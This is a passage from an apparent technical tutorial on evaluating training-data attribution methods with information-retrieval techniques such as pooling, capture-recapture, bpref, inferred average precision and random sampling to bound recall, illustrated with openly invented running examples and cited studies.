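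Sources disagree somewhat about how much pooling hurts systems that don't contribute to the pool. A TREC summary of the early studies concludes that these systems come to no harm, and that the missed documents are spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) calls pooled evaluation "inherently biased" against them. Both can be right, because the early studies used deep pools on fairly small collections. An attribution pool would be shallow compared with its corpus, so it is safer to assume that it would be biased.

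### Removing one method's unique finds

Search researchers measure this bias by rescoring one contributor as if it had never taken part. They first delete from the set of known relevant documents those that only this contributor found. If its score falls sharply, the pool would probably have been unfair to a similar system that did not contribute.

In the running example, only Method A found 80 of the influential documents. Without them, the pool holds 160 documents, of which Method A found 120, so its score falls from 83 to 75 percent. If we instead remove the 40 documents that only Method B found, the pool holds 200, of which Method B found 120, so its score falls from 67 to 60 percent.

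In *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, Lu, Moffat and Culpepper ran this test on TREC-8 and two larger web collections. They removed single lists, then whole groups of related lists. The table shows the average change in the removed systems' scores, measured with a version of average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top.

| Collection | Pool depth | One list removed | Related group removed |
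|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 10 | −1% | −4% |
| ClueWeb 2009 | 12 | −23% | −49% |
| ClueWeb 2010 | 20 | −18% | −43% |

The pools were shallow in all three cases, so depth alone can't explain the difference. Removing a whole group of related systems causes much larger losses than removing one, because when only one is removed, the others still find many of the same documents. An auditor who pools three gradient methods should therefore remove all three together.

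The test uses only documents that at least one method found, so removing a method cannot reveal a type of influential document that they all miss. A large drop is a clear warning, but a small one may only mean that the methods are similar.

### Choosing which methods contribute

A pool of similar methods requires less judging but misses more relevant training examples. Schoenegger and Roth's comparison of 12 methods across five fine-tuning tasks and seven base models can help in choosing which methods to pool. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, internal activations, embeddings from a separate text model, and word overlap.

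One study measured how well one method's scores predict which of two training examples another method will score higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65 percent only between word-overlap and text-embedding methods. If the budget allows three lists, a reasonable choice would be one each from a gradient method, an activation method, and either BM25 or text embeddings.

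It may still be worth including two methods from the same family. Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between the full rankings of plain gradient similarity and a version corrected with the inverse Hessian, even though each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. This may be partly because their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a ranking and its exact reverse count as perfectly predictable from each other. Because a pool contains only the top of each list, the correlation between rankings is the more useful measure here.

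The researchers also looked at the nearest neighbours of individual examples. BM25 often matched examples because they shared a prompt template, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. Gradients, activations and text embeddings sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about the model's knowledge cut-off date, although the texts have little in common. One method might add documents like these to a pool when another would miss them.

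However, Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement on 1,000 random documents for each model and task, not on the top results from a whole corpus. They also didn't test whether any document had influenced the model. Low agreement could mean that each method finds influential documents the others miss, or that some of them measure something other than influence.

Judging the pooled documents can help tell these apart. The auditor groups the documents by which methods returned them and compares the share in each group that turned out to be influential.

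| Returned by | Documents | Influential | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Method A only | 700 | 80 | 11% |
| Method B only | 700 | 40 | 6% |

Influential documents make up 0.04 percent of the whole corpus. The auditor doesn't know that figure, but if none of 300 random decoys is influential, the share is very probably below 1 percent. For each method, the share among the documents that only it found is well above 1 percent, so the methods complement each other.

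Suppose instead that none of Method B's 700 unique documents were influential. The auditor could judge the same documents for textual support. If several hundred of them stated the answer, Method B would be measuring support, and adding its list to an influence pool would give the auditor more documents to judge without finding any more influential ones. If none of them stated the answer, the method might be noisy. Running it again on a model trained with another seed would show whether it returned the same documents.

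The result also depends on the test used to check the documents. Tail-patch probably favours gradient methods, so documents that only those methods find would tend to pass, while documents that only other families find would tend to fail. The auditor should retrain the model without a sample of documents from each row before deciding that a method measures the wrong thing.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

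The overlap between two methods also gives an estimate of how many influential documents both of them missed. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Let *n*_A and *n*_B be the numbers of influential documents that the two methods found, and *n*_AB the number that both found. The estimated total is

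$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{200 \times 160}{120} \approx 267$$

Method A's estimated recall is 200/267, or 75 percent. This is closer than 83 percent to the true recall of 50 percent, but still far too high. Method A had the same score without its unique finds, because with two methods both calculations reduce to *n*_AB/*n*_B, the share of Method B's finds that Method A also found.

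The estimate would be right if Method A were equally likely to find any influential document, whether or not Method B had found it. In fact, Method A found 120 of the 160 documents that Method B found (75 percent) but only 80 of the 240 that Method B missed (33 percent). Its true recall is the average over both groups:

$$\frac{160}{400} \times 75\% \;+\; \frac{240}{400} \times 33.3\% \;=\; 50\%$$

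Capture-recapture uses only the 75 percent. When the methods tend to find the same documents (positive dependence), the estimated total is too low, so the estimated recall is too high.

Methods can be dependent in this way even if neither affects the other, because some documents are easier for both to find. Suppose 200 of the influential documents state the answer outright and the other 200 only make it more likely. Method A finds 150 of the first group and 50 of the second, while Method B finds 160 of the first and none of the second. If the two methods find documents independently within the first group, they should share 150 × 160/200 = 120 documents, which is the overlap in the example.

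An auditor who applied the formula only to the documents that state the answer would get the correct total of 200. For the other documents, the overlap is zero, so the formula gives no estimate. Separating documents by type therefore helps only if both methods find some of each type.

Dependence can also be negative. If the two methods tended to find different documents and had only 60 finds in common, the estimated total would be 533 and Method A's estimated recall would be 37.5 percent, which is too low. Schoenegger and Roth's results can't be used to determine whether positive or negative dependence is more likely, because two methods can disagree about ordinary documents and still find the same influential ones.

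Small judging errors can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of the 1,460 non-influential documents in the pool and makes no other mistakes. The counts become 240 for Method A, 202 for Method B and 129 for both, and the estimated total rises from 267 to 376. It rises because most false positives appear on only one list, and documents found by only one method increase the estimate of how many both methods missed. The new estimate is closer to the true total of 400 only because the judge's errors happen to offset the original underestimate.

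### Chao's lower bound

With three or more methods, an auditor can use an estimator that allows some documents to be harder to find than others. The statistician Anne Chao developed it for animal populations. Let *t* be the number of methods, *n* the number of different influential documents they found, *f*₁ the number that exactly one method found, and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. The estimated minimum total is

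$$\hat N_{\min} = n + \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

The idea is that many documents with only one finder suggest many with none. To see why this gives a lower bound, suppose each influential document has its own probability *p* of being found by any given method, and the methods work independently once *p* is fixed. Among *N* influential documents, the expected numbers with no finder, one finder and two finders are

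$$N\,\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^t], \qquad N t\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)^{t-1}], \qquad N\tfrac{t(t-1)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[p^2(1-p)^{t-2}]$$

where the averages are over documents. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the middle average is at most the product of the other two averages. Rearranging it shows that the expected number with no finder is at least the second term in Chao's formula, when *f*₁ and *f*₂ are at their expected values. The two are equal if every document has the same *p*, and the more *p* varies, the more documents the formula tends to miss.

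With only two methods, the formula adds little. Of the 240 influential documents that methods A and B found, 120 were found by only one method and 120 by both, so the estimate is 240 + 30 = 270, almost the same as before.

Suppose the auditor adds Method C, which lists 1,000 documents, 700 of them new to the pool. The list includes 150 influential documents, 40 of which are new to the pool.

| Number of methods that found it | Influential documents |
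|---|---|
| Three | 80 |
| Two | 70 |
| One | 130 |
| None (unknown to the auditor) | 120 |

The pool now contains 280 influential documents, and Method A's recall relative to it falls from 83 to 71 percent. Chao's formula adds ⅔ × 130²/140, or about 80, for an estimated total of about 360. Method A's recall is then at most about 55 percent, fairly close to the true 50. Adding the third method took 700 more judgments. It improved the estimate far more than the 40 new documents alone would have, because it also showed how many of the known documents only one method had found.

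Unlike the bound from the pool, this one holds only if its assumptions do. Chao's estimate can exceed the true total if the methods tend to find different documents, if their recall differs greatly, or if the judge accepts false positives. It is also unstable when *f*₂ is small. With only 5 documents in the "two" row instead of 70, the formula would add more than 1,100. An auditor should report Chao's estimate alongside the pool-relative figure.

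### New finds by depth

The auditor can also check how many influential documents each increase in depth adds. If the methods have already found nearly all of them, going deeper should add almost none. The invented record below, for Methods A and B, ends with the pool in the running example.

| Depth of each list | Documents in the pool | Influential | Share of the newly added documents |
|---|---|---|---|
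| 125 | 190 | 75 | 39% |
| 250 | 400 | 130 | 26% |
| 500 | 820 | 185 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 240 | 6% |

Each doubling of depth still adds 55 influential documents, so the pool has clearly missed some, and the falling share does not mean that the search is nearly complete. Going to depth 2,000 would probably add about another 55.

Lu and colleagues drew similar curves for search. In the two ClueWeb collections, more than a quarter of the documents that judges added between depths 4 and 10 were relevant. They suggest that about a fifth of the unjudged documents in the systems' top 50 could also be relevant, which would double the number of known relevant documents. In two early TREC collections, judges found 11 and 21 percent more relevant documents when they went from the usual depth of 100 to 200.

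Extending such a curve far beyond the data is risky. Zobel fitted one to TREC's pools and extended it from depth 100 to depth 500, where it predicted roughly twice as many relevant documents, but nobody judged the extra documents. In the invented record, adding 55 documents for every doubling until the end of the corpus would give a total of nearly 800, about twice the true number.

A curve that levels off doesn't prove the pool is complete either. Methods A and B could both find all 200 documents that state the answer and then find nothing more for thousands of ranks, while the other 200 influential documents sit near rank 50,000 on both lists. To detect them, the auditor would have to judge a sample of documents from outside the pool.

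## Scoring a ranking when most examples are unjudged

The default, as at TREC, is to count unjudged documents as not influential, which gives a new attribution method no credit for finding influential documents that the others missed. Suppose the auditor has judged only the documents listed by Methods A and B. Method C lists 1,000 documents, of which 300 have been judged and 700 have not. If 110 of the judged documents and 40 of the unjudged ones are influential, Method C's precision is 15 percent, but the default puts it at 11 percent.

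Search engines have the same problem. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, describe a neural search system for which 22.4 percent of the top ten results were unjudged. Its score on nDCG@10, which rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten, rose from 0.652 to 0.735 once those results were judged. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators graded 2,268 documents that two ranking systems had placed in their top five. They rated 27.8 percent of the documents without an existing positive label as useful, and rejected 37.5 percent of the documents with one.

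Researchers have proposed several measures that allow for missing judgments, but the default remains common. MacAvaney and Soldaini (2023), in *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation*, note that none of TREC's 2021 tasks officially used such a measure.

### How bpref works

*Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) proposed bpref ("binary preference"), which uses only judged documents. Applied to attribution, each judged influential example scores 1 minus the share of judged non-influential examples ranked above it, or 0 if the method didn't retrieve it. Bpref is the average of these scores.

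Write *J*⁺ for the judged influential examples, *J*⁻ for the judged non-influential ones, and *a*(*z*) for the number of judged non-influential examples ranked above *z*. As before, *R* is the retrieved set. Then

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{|J^+|}\sum_{z \in R \cap J^+}\left(1 - \frac{\min(a(z),\,b)}{b}\right), \qquad b = \min(|J^+|,\,|J^-|)$$

When non-influential examples outnumber influential ones, only the first *b* non-influential examples in the ranking count. The pool from Methods A and B has 240 influential and 1,460 non-influential documents, so *b* is 240. An influential document ranked below 240 judged non-influential ones therefore adds nothing to the score.

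This is the corrected formula, which trec_eval, the standard scoring program for search, has used since version 8.0. The 2004 formula always divides by the number of judged relevant documents. Buckley (2005) explains in *bpref bug* that the earlier code instead divided by the number of judged non-relevant documents *retrieved* when that number was smaller. The error hardly mattered for lists of 1,000 documents, but in a TREC task with lists of 20, average scores were 50 percent higher after the correction. Attribution lists are often that short, so an auditor should check which formula the software uses.

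Here is one method's top ten:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential? | yes | ? | no | yes | ? | ? | no | yes | ? | ? |

The auditor has judged four examples influential, one of which isn't on the list, and four non-influential, two of which aren't on the list. The influential example at rank 1 has no judged non-influential example above it and scores 1. The one at rank 4 has one of the four non-influential examples above it and scores 0.75, and the one at rank 8 has two above it and scores 0.5.

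$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0}{4} = 0.56$$

The 2004 formula gives the same result here, but the faulty code would give 0.38.

Suppose the corpus contains 36 more influential examples that nobody has judged, none of them on this list. Recall falls from 3/4 to 3/40, but bpref stays at 0.56 because unjudged examples don't enter the formula. If the auditor later found and judged all 36, bpref would fall to 0.056. So bpref is useful for comparing rankings when judgments are missing, but it doesn't estimate recall.

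### Inferred average precision

Average precision is a common measure in document search. It takes the precision of the list down to each relevant document's rank, then averages these values, counting 0 for relevant documents not retrieved. If unjudged examples count as non-influential, the list above scores (1 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 0)/4 = 0.47.

Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, estimate what average precision would be if someone had judged the whole pool. They start by describing average precision as the expected result of a random experiment. Pick a relevant document at random, pick a rank at random between 1 and that document's rank, and record 1 if the document there is relevant and 0 if it isn't. For a judged influential example at rank *k*, the estimated precision is

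$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\left(\frac{p_k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{i_k}{i_k+n_k}\right)$$

where *p*ₖ is the number of pool documents ranked above *k*, whether judged or not, and *i*ₖ and *n*ₖ are the numbers of judged influential and judged non-influential examples above *k*. The term 1/*k* is the chance of picking the example itself, which is known to be influential. The rest is the chance of picking a pool document above it, multiplied by the estimated share of such documents that are influential. Documents outside the pool still count as non-influential. (Yilmaz and Aslam also add a small constant to the counts to avoid dividing by zero.)

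If all ten documents in the example are in the pool, the estimate at rank 4 is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625, because one of the two judged examples above it is influential. The estimate at rank 8 is 0.5625, so inferred average precision is (1 + 0.625 + 0.5625 + 0)/4 = 0.55.

The formula assumes that the judged documents are a random sample of the pool, since it uses them to represent the unjudged ones. Suppose an auditor with a small budget judges only the top 125 documents from each of Methods A and B. According to the earlier record of finds by depth, 75 of those 190 distinct documents are influential, or 39 percent. Only 165 of the other 1,510 documents in the pool are influential, or 11 percent. Using the 39 percent for the unjudged documents would make the lists look much better than they are.

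A random sample of the pool can also be used to estimate a method's recall relative to the pool. The estimate is the share of the sample's influential documents that the method retrieved. If a sample of 170 documents contains 24 influential ones and Method A retrieved 20 of them, its estimated recall is 83 percent. This estimate does not account for influential documents outside the pool.

The auditor has to record which pool documents are unjudged, because the formula treats them differently from documents outside the pool. The trec_eval change log (NIST, 2006) specifies a label of −1 for unjudged pool documents.

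### Condensed lists and rank-biased precision

A simpler approach is to delete the unjudged documents and score the condensed list that remains. This leaves five of the ten results above, in the order influential, non-influential, influential, non-influential, influential. Average precision on this list is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5 + 0)/4 = 0.57.

Condensed average precision is close to bpref, differing only in how it penalises mistakes. Both count the judged non-influential examples above each influential one. Condensed average precision divides that count by the influential example's rank in the condensed list, while bpref divides it by *b*. If *b* is 240 and the condensed list starts with a non-influential example followed by an influential one, the mistake lowers the influential example's score by 1/240 of a point under bpref, but by half a point under condensed average precision. An auditor who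 cares about the first few results should prefer condensed average precision.

Condensed lists can overrate a new method. Deleting Method C's 700 unjudged documents leaves 300, of which 110 are influential, so its precision appears to be 37 percent instead of the true 15 percent. The estimate is too high because the pool contains 73 percent of Method C's influential documents but only 22 percent of its non-influential ones. The same imbalance affects bpref. Buckley and Voorhees say that bpref is valid if, at any given rank, relevant and non-relevant documents are equally likely to be in the pool, and warn that this may not be true for a very different system.

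*Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008), by Moffat and Zobel, takes a different approach, partly because someone using a search engine can't tell what it has missed. Their measure assumes that a reader moves from each result to the next with a fixed probability *p*:

$$\text{RBP} = (1-p)\sum_{i \geq 1} r_i\,p^{\,i-1}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if the result at rank *i* is relevant and 0 if not. The weights add up to 1, so the total weight of the unjudged ranks, called the residual, is the most the score could rise. Park's *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* describes the resulting interval, which runs from the score if every unjudged document is non-relevant to the score if they are all relevant.

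With *p* = 0.8, the example list scores 0.34, and the residual is 0.48, of which 0.11 comes from everything below rank 10. The true score is therefore between 0.34 and 0.82. An auditor can see from the width of this interval that the list needs more judgments, which they couldn't see from a single number.

The interval doesn't account for influential examples missing from the list, because rank-biased precision doesn't measure recall. Lu and colleagues point out that a similar residual is hard to calculate for measures based on recall, because they depend on the unknown total number of relevant documents. If *p* is set to 0.8, the reader looks at five results on average, so most of a list of 1,000 has almost no effect on the score.

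| Measure | Score for the example list | Treatment of unjudged examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.47 | Counts them as non-influential |
| bpref | 0.56 | Leaves them out |
| Inferred average precision | 0.55 | Estimates their influential share from a random sample |
| Condensed average precision | 0.57 | Deletes them and closes the gaps |
| Rank-biased precision | 0.34 to 0.82 | Gives an interval |

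Adding the 36 unjudged influential examples would change none of these scores.

### Experiments with deleted judgments

Buckley and Voorhees tested these measures by deleting judgments from three well-judged TREC collections, keeping a random 90 percent to 1 percent of them, and checking whether the ranking of search systems stayed the same. The ranking by bpref stayed close to the original (a Kendall's tau above 0.9) until only half the judgments remained on the least stable collection, and until only a quarter remained on TREC-8. The ranking by average precision changed sooner, and average precision scores fell steadily as relevant documents lost their judgments.

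These experiments used a variant called bpref-10, which replaces the divisor with the number of relevant documents plus ten to keep the score from depending on only one or two comparisons. They also ran on the faulty code, but the correlations hardly changed when Buckley repeated the experiments with the corrected code.

Yilmaz and Aslam compared bpref-10 with inferred average precision on TREC-8. Their reference was average precision computed from all the judgments, and the error in the table is each measure's root-mean-square difference from it.

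| Judgments kept | tau, bpref-10 | tau, inferred | Error, bpref-10 | Error, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.148 | 0.027 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.197 | 0.046 |

The two measures ranked the systems about equally well, but inferred average precision was much closer to the true score. The test favoured this measure because the researchers deleted judgments at random, as its formula assumes.

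Missing judgments aren't random in practice, since they depend on which systems contributed to the pool and how deep it went. In *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, Sakai (2009) therefore reduced the number of pooled systems and documents rather than deleting judgments at random. Condensed lists had done well in earlier tests with random deletion, but in Sakai's tests they were not necessarily better than the same measures with the usual default of counting unjudged documents as nonrelevant. Condensed average precision still generally did better than bpref and rank-biased precision.

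Fröbe and colleagues created realistic gaps in the judgments by leaving out one research group's contribution at a time. They also tested bootstrapping, which fills each gap with a random label, with probabilities based on how common each label is in the pool and in the system's own judged results. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a distribution of possible scores. The table shows Kendall's tau for system rankings by nDCG.

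| Collection | Unjudged documents that were non-relevant | Default | Condensed list | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 96% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| ClueWeb09 | 80% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| ClueWeb12 | 67% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The default of treating unjudged documents as irrelevant worked well when nearly all of them were irrelevant, and badly when a third were relevant. For an attribution audit, this suggests judging a small random sample of the new method's unjudged results before choosing a measure. 94 percent of Method C's unjudged results are non-influential, so the default would mislead less than a condensed list.

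### What changes for attribution

No published study appears to have scored attribution methods with any of these measures. A search system usually returns a limited list, so a relevant document missing from it earns 0 under bpref. Many attribution methods score every training example, so the auditor can rank the whole corpus and find the position of every judged example. Suppose the fourth influential example in the earlier list is at rank 40,000, and the other two non-influential ones are at ranks 900 and 60,000. The fourth influential example then has three of the four non-influential ones above it and earns 0.25, which raises bpref from 0.56 to 0.63. The auditor can't do this if the method scored only part of the corpus.

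Influence also comes in degrees and can be negative, whereas bpref requires each judged example to be labeled either relevant or not. *Structure-Preserving Graph Contrastive Learning for Mathematical Information Retrieval* (2026) handles graded labels in a search for mathematical formulas by calculating bpref twice, first counting only scores of 3 or 4 out of 4 as relevant, then counting any score above 0. An auditor could do the same with two thresholds for influence. But both versions would group opponents, which lower the query's score, with examples that have no effect.

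Exact copies of a document cause a further problem because they usually get identical attribution scores, and the software has to put them in some order. IRIT's *Tie-breaking Bias in IR* explains that trec_eval orders tied documents by their names, so a system's score depends partly on luck. If five copies of an influential page are tied with a non-influential page, renaming a file could change bpref. It is better to give half credit for a tie.

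### A pairwise score weighted by effect size

The following measure is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it. It compares every pair of judged examples and gives more weight to pairs whose effects differ more. Let *e*(*z*) be the measured effect of example *z*, for instance from retraining, and *s*(*z*) its attribution score. Then

$$W = \frac{\sum_{e(x) > e(y)} \big(e(x)-e(y)\big)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{e(x) > e(y)} \big(e(x)-e(y)\big)}$$

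where *c*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if *s*(*x*) > *s*(*y*), ½ if the scores are tied, and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

Suppose four examples have effects of 0.10 (P), 0.02 (Q), 0 (X) and −0.04 (Y). One method ranks them P, X, Q, Y and another ranks them Q, P, X, Y. Each method puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order.

| Ranking | bpref (threshold 0.01) | Pairs in the right order | Weighted score *W* |
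|---|---|---|---|
| P, X, Q, Y | 0.75 | 5 of 6 | 0.95 |
| Q, P, X, Y | 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.01, P and Q both count as influential, so the ranking that puts Q first gets a perfect bpref. That ranking's weighted score is lower because P has five times the effect of Q. Putting Y first would lower the weighted score the most, since Y is an opponent and its effect is furthest from P's.

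Search researchers also use pairwise judgments. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) says that people agree more often on which of two documents is more relevant than on how relevant each one is. Comparing all pairs requires many judgments, so the study samples fewer than seven pairs per document. An auditor who measures effects by retraining doesn't need to sample pairs, because measuring each example's effect once is enough to compare them all.

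Noise is a bigger concern. Suppose the pool has 240 examples with an effect of 0.01 and 1,460 with no effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. About a quarter of the total weight then comes from pairs with no real difference, which pulls every method's score towards 0.5. The auditor should leave out pairs whose difference is too small to distinguish from noise. Like bpref, this measure covers only judged examples, so it can't show how many influential ones are missing.

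### Filling the gaps with a language model

A language model can also judge the unjudged documents. MacAvaney and Soldaini tested an extreme case, in which people had identified only one relevant passage per query. Their "one-shot labelling" shows a model the query, the known passage and an unjudged passage, and uses its answer as a relevance score. With their best prompt, the resulting system rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.92 with rankings from the full TREC judgments. Counting every other passage as non-relevant gave a tau between −0.20 and 0.44.

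However, the individual labels were poor. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 0.6, because the models couldn't reliably identify less obvious relevant passages. MacAvaney and Soldaini conclude that the method is probably inadequate for estimating recall, and they used only measures that don't depend on recall.

*LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin, 2024) deleted 90 percent of the relevant labels from three TREC collections and had GPT-3.5 replace them. The resulting system rankings correlated with the original ones at a tau of 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.51 to 0.72 when the missing labels were counted as non-relevant. But the deleted labels were all for passages that people had found at least related to the query, so a model that accepted nearly everything could have done well. In a real audit, most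 unjudged documents are non-influential.

False positives were common in another test. *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's relevance grades with people's on 917 passages from a conversational search task. In the main one-shot setting, the model gave the top grade to 222 passages, while people gave it to 23. With grades reduced to relevant or not relevant, the model marked as relevant 29 percent of the passages that people had judged irrelevant, and missed 17 percent of those they had judged relevant. If 40 of 10,000 unjudged documents were relevant, a model with these error rates would mark about 2,900 as relevant but be right about only 33 of them, so its count would be useless for estimating recall.

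Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also found that filling only the gaps can bias the comparison between a new system and older ones. The new system's unjudged results get the model's labels, while older systems keep mostly human ones, so a generous model favours the new system and a strict one penalises it. The bias grew with the number of gaps. They recommend having the model label the whole pool, so that every system is scored with labels from the same source.

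Recent studies still find problems with language models' labels, even though current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5. *NormasTCU* (2026) reports that language models were too generous when judging specialised Brazilian documents, and that their labels were inadequate for comparing systems by precision or recall in the top ten. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that, in a large earlier comparison, system rankings based on model labels matched those based on reference judgments less closely for individual topics than overall, which matters when auditing a single query.

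*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) instead trains a separate classifier for each topic on one person's judgments, and finds that these classifiers agree with people better than prompted language models do. An auditor could train one on the judged part of a pool to find more supporting examples, though it would be less reliable for judging influence. Whichever model labels the unjudged documents, the auditor should first measure both kinds of error on a random sample of judged documents that the model hasn't seen, and then report the scores with and without the model's labels.

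## Sampling the unexamined examples

To find out how many influential examples lie outside the pool, an auditor has to judge some examples from outside it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that judging only the items a search selected can't bound how many relevant items it missed. Their argument compares a case where none of the unselected items is relevant with one where all of them are. The judgments on the selected items are the same in both cases, so the auditor can't use them to tell which case is real. Capture-recapture avoids this problem only by making assumptions about how the methods overlap.

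A random sample from outside the pool doesn't require these assumptions. Lawyers and medical researchers already use such samples to check searches of large document collections. No published study appears to have estimated an attribution method's recall this way, so the audits worked through here are proposals with invented numbers.

### Weighting each find by its chance of selection

Suppose the auditor decides in advance how likely each example is to be judged. Write π(*z*) for that probability, *J* for the set of examples judged, and *y*(*z*) for the verdict, which is 1 if *z* is influential and 0 if not. The estimated total number of influential examples, and the estimated recall of a retrieved set *R*, are

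$$\hat N = \sum_{z \in J} \frac{y(z)}{\pi(z)} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{z \in J \cap R} \frac{y(z)}{\pi(z)}$$

An influential example with a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts as 200 examples if the auditor draws it and as none otherwise, so on average it counts as one. Over many samples, the estimated total averages to the true total, provided that every influential example has some chance of selection. This method is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Pool documents have a selection probability π of 1 because the auditor judges all of them, so each influential one counts once.

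### A uniform sample

In the million-document example, the pool from Methods A and B contains 240 influential documents, 200 of which Method A found. The other 998,300 documents include 160 more influential ones, but the auditor doesn't know this number. The auditor draws 5,000 of these documents uniformly at random, so each influential document in the sample represents about 200 influential documents. The expected number of influential documents in the sample is 0.8.

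| Influential documents found | Chance of this result | Estimated total | Estimated recall of Method A | Lower limit on recall (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 240 | 83% | 24% |
| 1 | 36% | 440 | 45% | 17% |
| 2 | 14% | 639 | 31% | 13% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 839 or more | 24% or less | 11% or less |

Method A's true recall is 50 percent. The most likely result is no finds at all, which makes the pool look complete.

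The lower limit shows how little that result proves. If a share *q* of the unexamined documents is influential, the chance that *n* random draws contain none of them is approximately

$$(1-q)^n$$

This falls to 5 percent when *q* is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Here 3/5,000 of 998,300 documents is about 599, so the pool could have missed up to that many influential documents. The total could then be as high as 839, and Method A's recall as low as 24 percent.

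To certify a recall of at least 70 percent, the auditor would have to show that the total is no more than 285, and so that the pool missed at most 45. By the rule of three, this takes about 65,500 judgments, all negative. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's exact formula reduces the number to about 62,900, nearly three quarters as many as TREC-8's judges made for all 50 topics. If each judgment took 16 training runs, the audit would need about a million runs. In this example the auditor would rightly fail, because a sample that large would contain about ten influential documents, so not all the judgments would be negative.

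Choosing documents more cleverly can't remove most of this cost. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum for any audit whose certificates are reliable wherever the missed items happen to be, even if the auditor chooses each item in light of earlier verdicts. When the search has in fact missed nothing, the average number of unselected items judged must be at least

$$(1-\beta-\delta)\,\frac{N_0}{m}$$

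where *N*₀ is the number of unselected items, *m* is the number of misses to rule out, δ is the allowed chance of a wrong certificate, and β is the allowed chance of failing to certify a search that missed nothing. With *m* = 46 and both chances at 5 percent, the minimum is about 19,500. The proof assumes that each test covers one item, so it doesn't apply to retraining on random subsets, which tests many examples in each run.

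### A confidence interval for recall

The estimated recall is too high on average, even though the estimated total is right on average. Recall has the total in its denominator, so underestimating the total raises recall by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the uniform sample, the estimated total averages the correct 400, but the estimated recall averages 59 percent instead of 50. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives a similar example from document search. With 100 documents sampled from the retrieved set and 100 from the rest, the estimates averaged 31 percent when the true recall was 25 percent.

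The usual "plus or minus" margin doesn't work well for recall either. It assumes the estimates follow a symmetric bell curve, and it calculates their spread from the relevant documents found by sampling. If the sample from outside the retrieved set contains no relevant documents, the result is recall of 100 percent, plus or minus zero. In TREC's 2009 legal search task, the formula put the upper limit on one team's recall at 107 percent, even though the team had missed several known relevant documents. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, intervals that should have contained the true recall 95 percent of the time did so only 86 percent of the time on average.

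Webber recommends simulating the unjudged documents, with retrieved and unretrieved documents handled separately. For each group, the simulation starts from a weak prior, equivalent to having seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one, and updates it with the sample. It then draws the number of relevant documents in each group from the resulting beta-binomial distribution and calculates recall. After 40,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the recall values form the interval. Average coverage was at or near 95 percent in all three of Webber's test scenarios. For the uniform sample with no finds, this method gives Method A an interval of about 27 to 83 percent. The known contents of the pool determine the upper limit.

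Webber's intervals have 95 percent coverage on average, so coverage can be lower for a particular corpus. An auditor who wants a guarantee needs an exact lower limit, like those in the table. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend these limits to retrieved sets too large to judge in full. They combine a low estimate of the number of relevant items inside the set with a high estimate of the number outside it.

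In a worked example, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A sample of 500 selected sentences contains 100 relevant ones, so the selected set holds at least 4,983. A sample of 300 unselected sentences contains none, so the search missed at most 853. Recall is therefore at least 85 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This took only 800 judgments because relevant sentences are common, at an estimated 6 percent of the collection, compared with 0.04 percent for influential documents in the running example.

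Webber found that, when both groups need sampling, making about 20 percent of the judgments on the retrieved set and 80 percent on the rest gave close to the narrowest intervals across the searches tested.

### Sampling in bands
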